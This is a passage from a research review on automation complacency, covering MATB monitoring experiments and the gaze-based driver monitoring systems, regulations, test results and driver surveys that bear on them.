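Singh and colleagues (1997) tested a centrally placed automated display with 12 people who had no flying experience. Six worked with automation that always caught 87.5% of malfunctions, and six with automation that alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. As in the 1993 experiment, detection was poor when reliability was constant and better when it varied. The researchers concluded that a central position does not prevent complacency. They found no sign that participants had sacrificed one task for another, so the new layout seems to have done no harm.

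With six people in each group, a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. The experiment also lacked gaze data, so the reason for the failure is unclear. People may have looked at the central gauges no more than they would have at gauges on the edge, or they may have looked more and still missed the abnormal readings. Duley's superimposed display suggests that the second explanation is at least possible.

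Only a few displays can fit in the middle of a real cockpit, so moving one there pushes another out. If the automation seldom fails, the displaced display may be one that pilots need every few seconds.

### Handing the task back

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) temporarily removed the automation instead. Participants did the usual tracking and fuel tasks while monitoring automated engine gauges over three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group did the monitoring by hand for 10 minutes before the automation resumed. In another group, only people whose detection so far had fallen below a set standard did this. Comparison groups kept the automation throughout.

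All the groups were poor at catching failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. After monitoring manually for 10 minutes, both groups that had been given the task back caught significantly more failures than before. This is the clearest improvement in detection from any method tested on the MATB, and it lasted after manual control ended.

The improvement is more convincing in the group where everyone took over the gauges than in the group selected for low scores. People selected for a low score tend to do better next time anyway, because part of the low score was bad luck. A fair comparison for them would be people in the automated groups who also fell below the standard.

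Why the method works is less certain, because the researchers did not record gaze. Ten minutes of manual monitoring may have restored a habit of looking at the gauges that continued afterwards. It may instead have reminded people what an abnormal reading looks like, so they took in more from the same number of looks. Or they may have seen many malfunctions in a short time and begun to expect more. Eye tracking before and after the manual period would separate the first explanation from the other two.

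During the 10 minutes, people have an extra task, and their performance on the others may suffer. It could suffer more in a cockpit. Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues studied airline pilots in a full-flight simulator for *Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior*. They associated high automation with better flying and lower workload, but also with less time looking at important flight parameters. Switching the automation off would probably make pilots look at those parameters more, but also fly less accurately and work harder. Much of the extra looking would serve to control the aircraft, as it did for the pilots Jarvis recorded, and might stop when the autopilot came back on.

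An airline could limit the drawbacks of manual control by scheduling it for quiet periods, and perhaps by letting pilots choose when to take over. In the Army study, aviators scored much better on the communications task when they decided on each change than when the system imposed it (62 and 77 against 48 and 41). But they also spent about half as much of their dwell time on the fuel task while it was automated, roughly 13% against 26%. Vogl and colleagues count this as a benefit because they treat less looking as a sign of trust. However, the automation was only about 80% reliable on that task, so the same figures could also indicate complacency.

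Returning the task only to people who need it would also limit the drawbacks. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy could identify these people because their automation failed often enough to give each participant a detection score within 40 minutes. A pilot whose equipment fails once in several years has no such score, so an aircraft's systems would have to detect some other sign that the pilot has stopped monitoring.

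## Do warnings triggered by gaze work?

A camera that films an operator's eyes can provide evidence, before anything fails, that monitoring has lapsed. Many cars now have a driver monitoring system that uses such a camera to warn drivers who look away from the road for too long. The system could fail to help if it doesn't detect that a driver has looked away, if the driver ignores the warning or looks up only briefly, or if the driver looks at the road and still misses the hazard.

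### From camera to warning

An infrared camera films the driver's face, and software estimates where the driver is looking. A background study hosted by the European Commission suggests using eye direction where possible and head direction when the camera cannot capture the eyes. Head direction is less reliable because a driver can face the road while looking down at a phone.

The software then applies a rule that defines inattention. The simplest rule limits the length of a single look away from the road. But a driver who repeatedly looks down for 3 seconds and up for 1 second never exceeds a limit of 3.5 seconds, despite looking down 75% of the time. A rule that also limited total time looking away to, say, 10 seconds in any 30 would catch this driver after 13 seconds.

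If the driver breaks the rule, the car gives a warning, which usually gets stronger if the driver doesn't respond. Mueller and colleagues explain that designers often start with a mild warning to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving. A driver who is looking elsewhere will probably miss a message on a display, so sounds or vibrations follow. As a last resort for drivers who ignore every warning, some cars slow down and lock the driver out of the automation.

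Subaru's DriverFocus, for example, responds to distraction with three beeps and a message to keep eyes on the road, according to *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025). It gives no distraction warnings while the turn signal is on or the car is reversing, since drivers then have good reason to look to the side or behind. The warning may come sooner if the car detects an obstacle ahead. Unlike most camera systems in the United States, it also works when the driver is steering without assistance.

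### Hands or eyes

Many cars instead check whether the driver is holding the steering wheel. The Teslas that Mueller and colleagues studied had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it to monitor drivers at the time and relied on sensors that detected small turning forces on the wheel. A driver can apply these forces without looking up, while resting a hand on the wheel may not produce enough force to detect, even if the driver is watching the road.

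Both problems appeared in the recordings. In 52% of the cases where a reminder did not escalate and the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was on the wheel before the reminder began. Drivers also stopped 126 of the 3,858 reminders by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

The American Automobile Association's *Driver Monitoring Fact Sheet* (2022) describes a direct comparison of two cars that monitored drivers with cameras and two that sensed steering input. The association's researchers drove each car behind another car for safety. In each ten-minute test, they took their hands off the wheel and faced the road while looking down, or turned both head and eyes towards the centre console, or tried to fool the system.

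According to CarPro's *AAA tests how well driver monitoring systems work*, camera-based systems warned drivers facing the console 51 seconds sooner than steering-based systems did. The steering-based systems allowed up to 5.65 minutes of continuous distraction, while the camera-based systems allowed 2.25 minutes in the ten-minute drive. These figures may not be directly comparable, since CarPro describes only the first as continuous. Neither kind of system switched off the automation after repeated warnings.

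The test supports the claim that cameras are quicker than steering sensors to detect that a driver has looked away. It can't show how ordinary drivers respond, because the drivers were researchers who deliberately ignored the road.

### The European rule

The European Union requires cars to have a distraction warning system that also works in manual driving. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023), the requirement applies from July 7, 2024. The technical details are in the Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023).

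The rule counts only looks directed at least 30° below the driver's eye level. By default, it excludes looks at the windscreen and windows, or within 10° of them. The permitted length of a look depends on speed. The table shows the longest look a car may allow before it gives a warning, and how far the car travels in that time.

| Speed | Longest look down before a warning | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
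| 20 km/h | 6 seconds | 33 metres |
| 49 km/h | 6 seconds | 82 metres |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 seconds | 49 metres |
| 130 km/h | 3.5 seconds | 126 metres |

In difficult conditions that the manufacturer has declared in advance, the car may wait another 1.5 seconds before warning the driver. The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration. Drivers can switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

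The limits are longer than those researchers use. The background study hosted by the Commission calls 2 seconds the most widely recognised threshold for a look away from the road. The European Transport Safety Council's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which looking away for more than 2 seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

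The Tempe crash shows how much it could matter whether a warning comes after 2 seconds of looking away or after 3.5. The operator began her last look down 6 seconds before impact, so a warning after 3.5 seconds would have come 2.5 seconds before impact. If she had taken 0.7 seconds to look up, like the average driver in the experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, she would have seen the road 1.8 seconds before impact instead of about 1 second. Given her reaction time, she could have slowed the car but not stopped it. A warning after 2 seconds would have brought her eyes up about 3.3 seconds before impact, which might have been enough time to stop.

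A 2-second limit would also produce many more warnings. Morando, Gershon and colleagues recorded drivers' glances with Autopilot on, and more than a fifth of the non-driving glances down or to the centre of the dashboard lasted longer than 2 seconds. Most glances this long cause no harm, and drivers who are warned every few minutes may switch the system off.

The rule also doesn't cover many looks away from the road. Someone who stares at the scenery through a side window, or at a phone mounted against the windscreen, may never trigger a warning. Someone who looks up briefly every 3 seconds may not trigger one either, unless the manufacturer has gone beyond the minimum. Under the rule, a very short look up doesn't restart the count, but manufacturers set the threshold, which can be as low as 50 milliseconds.

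To check a system, testers have at least one person look at places such as the driver's lap and the infotainment display. By default, this person has no facial hair and wears no glasses, hat or mask, so a system can pass after being tested only on a face that is easy to film. The test checks the warning itself, not whether drivers look down less because of it.

### Rules for assisted driving

A manufacturer may design a car to turn off the European distraction warning while the car is helping with steering and speed, provided that the assistance system has suitable driver monitoring of its own. *UN Regulation No 171*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, sets international rules for this kind of assistance and came into force on September 22, 2024.

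Gaze is becoming more important as these rules change. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed standards that would let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The standards would also let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. ETSC considers the technology risky.

GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle regulations, lists an April 2026 proposal to let cars travel at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads without prompting drivers to hold the wheel. Another proposal from that month, which it summarises in *UN R171* (2026), includes stronger monitoring of disengaged drivers. Steering sensors can't monitor a driver whose hands are off the wheel, so the car has to rely on the camera. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in March 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation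 forum adopted a regulation on distraction warnings modelled on the European one.

Safety ratings put pressure on manufacturers but are not legally binding. By late 2020, Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, had begun to rate how well assistance systems monitor drivers, while US regulators had no comparable ratings or standards, according to IIHS. In September 2024, Mueller and colleagues described the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's guidance on designing driver assistance displays and controls as almost a decade out of date. The US regulator was then collecting data on how existing safeguards worked in practice.

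IIHS started its own ratings in 2024. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that none of 14 systems met all the institute's requirements for monitoring drivers. Ford's systems came close but did not detect when drivers' hands were busy with something else. BMW's did not react when the testers covered the camera or the driver's face, and the Mercedes-Benz system had no driver-facing camera.

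### How drivers adapt to reminders

Drivers usually respond to reminders to pay attention. *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) followed 27 drivers over 14 months and 354,768 miles driven with a Level 2 system switched on, and describes them as "highly responsive" to the system's reminders. But a driver can respond to every reminder and still look away just as often between them.

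The month-long Tesla study shows how people can adapt to reminders. The car's reminders depended on steering input, not gaze, but drivers could develop similar habits with a gaze system. The car first showed a silent message and a flashing light on the central display. If the driver did nothing for up to about 15 seconds, beeps usually followed. Eventually the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot's steering for the rest of the trip.

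| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts among all 14 drivers | 9 | 1 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the timing of the sequence and found "windows of opportunity" for other activities. Drivers let go of the wheel more often but responded before the car took stronger action. By the fourth week, they took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder than in the first. They took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel in both weeks.

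The fall in escalated reminders is still a benefit, since the longest periods of disengagement are probably the most dangerous. The fall in lockouts is weaker evidence because one driver accounted for 12 of the 16. Three of that driver's lockouts also seem to have had little immediate effect, since the driver tried to turn Autopilot back on afterwards.

IIHS president David Harkey says in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that people will nudge the wheel every few seconds if a system teaches them that this is what paying attention means. A gaze system could likewise teach people to glance up every 3 seconds. That would be a better habit than nudging the wheel, because a glance at the road can reveal a hazard. It would also prevent the very long looks away from the road that an average conceals. But a driver who looks up only to avoid a warning may look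 down again before working out what the traffic is doing.

Warnings can also draw drivers' eyes away from the road. In the Tesla, the first-stage reminder to attend to driving appeared on the display. During these reminders, the share of time that drivers spent looking at the display rose from 12% to 32%, while the share spent looking at the road, mirrors or windows fell from 77% to 56%.

In *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer recorded 14 people who each drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise for a month. This system allows hands-free driving and uses a camera to judge attention from the direction of the driver's head. When it handed back control, the share of glances at the road fell from 83% in the 5 seconds before to 68% in the 5 seconds after, while the share at the instrument panel rose from 8% to 27%. Drivers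 were probably trying to find out what had happened at the moment they needed to steer. Those with their hands off the wheel took 2.4 seconds to take over, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with at least one hand on it.

The 83% is close to what is normal in manual driving. The camera's warnings might have kept drivers' eyes on the road, but the study can't confirm this because nobody drove with the warnings switched off. The drivers had also passed checks of their driving records and knew that researchers were filming them, either of which might have affected where they looked. To measure the effect of the warnings, researchers could switch them on for a random half of drivers with the same car and compare the number of long looks away in each half.

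### Wrong and unwelcome warnings

A system that misses few distracted drivers will tend to warn some attentive ones. Changes in light and in the driver's position or appearance make gaze harder to estimate. Even an accurate estimate of gaze direction can lead to a wrong warning, because direction doesn't always reveal why the driver looked away.

Cox and colleagues surveyed 3,475 owners of Subarus with DriverFocus in September 2024. Among drivers who used the system, 97% had received at least one distraction warning in the previous 30 days, and 12% said they had never been distracted when they received one. When drivers thought a warning was wrong, 52% said they had been changing lanes and 37% said they had been looking at or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls.

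Many warnings of the second kind were probably correct. A driver adjusting the radio may not feel distracted but has still looked away from the road. The lane-change warnings are harder to explain because using the turn signal suppresses them. Some of these drivers may not have signalled, or may have misremembered. Errors are more likely among the warnings that 595 drivers said they received while not distracted and, in most cases, not looking away. Their most common explanation, given by 31%, was that they had been shifting in their seat.

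Tesla users also describe errors. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 of them, mostly men, whom she found through online communities. Some said the system had switched itself off because they had stopped monitoring it, and others said it had switched itself off although they were supervising it.

Besides annoying drivers, false warnings might teach them to put off responding, as student pilots learned to do in the experiment by Wickens and colleagues when their alarm was mostly wrong. In the Subaru survey, only 4% had turned the monitoring off in their personal settings, most often because they received too many warnings. Cox and colleagues point out that drivers who receive many warnings are probably the ones who could benefit most.

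Most owners surveyed liked the system. About 63% of those who used it agreed it helped them avoid distractions, and 19% believed a warning had helped them avoid a crash. However, owners can't know what would have happened without the warning. Only 1.7% of the owners Subaru invited completed the survey, and most respondents were over 60. Comparing the crash records of owners who leave the system on with those of owners who turn it off would not show whether the warnings prevent crashes either, because the two groups probably drive differently.

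### Prompts in a laboratory cockpit

Researchers have tried a similar idea with ICUa (Integrated Cognitive User assistance), a version of the MATB that tracks a person's fixations while they do the tracking, fuel and system monitoring tasks by hand. If a task has been going wrong for 2 seconds and the person isn't looking at it, the program highlights the task in red. It also places an arrow where the person is looking, pointing towards the task. Both disappear once the person looks at the task.

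In a 2024 report, the researchers describe testing 24 people, who each did four three-minute trials that were easy or difficult, with or without the prompts. Tracker failures left only 13 people for the main comparison, which used the difficult trials. Their tasks were in a failed state for an average total of 72 seconds without the prompts and 67 seconds with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. How people divided their gaze between the tasks did not clearly change either.

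The study had too few people to show that the prompts were useless. The published statistics are compatible with anything from about 13 seconds more failure time to 23 seconds less, the latter being a reduction of almost a third. The prompts also had limited room to help, because about half of the failures ended within 2 seconds, before a prompt could appear. But some prompts stayed on the screen for more than 17 seconds, so people evidently did not always look where the arrow pointed. They may have been too busy or decided to finish what they were doing first.

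ICUa's software can always detect when a task is going wrong, but real automation often can't. If the automation missed a failure, a warning that relied on it could not direct people to the problem. A program could instead prompt people who had not looked at a gauge for some time, whether or not anything was wrong. To set that time, the designer would need a normative sampling rate. Most of these prompts would direct people to a gauge that was working normally, and people might learn to ignore them.

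### Looking without noticing

A camera cannot establish that a driver has noticed a hazard or intends to act on it. Mueller and colleagues likewise note that all current monitoring systems can only infer a driver's engagement from behaviour. A driver who looks up at a beep meets the gaze requirement immediately, even if they are still thinking about the message on their phone.

In the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, most of the drivers who hit the obstacle were already looking where a gaze warning would have directed them. They needed to know that the car would not steer around the obstacle, but a car cannot warn drivers of this if it has failed to detect the obstacle.

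Gaze warnings could also make gaze a poorer measure of attention. A driver who watches the road without prompting probably has some interest in what is there. Once drivers learn that looking down triggers a warning, some will look up mainly to avoid it, and their eye recordings will look much the same as those of drivers who look up unprompted.
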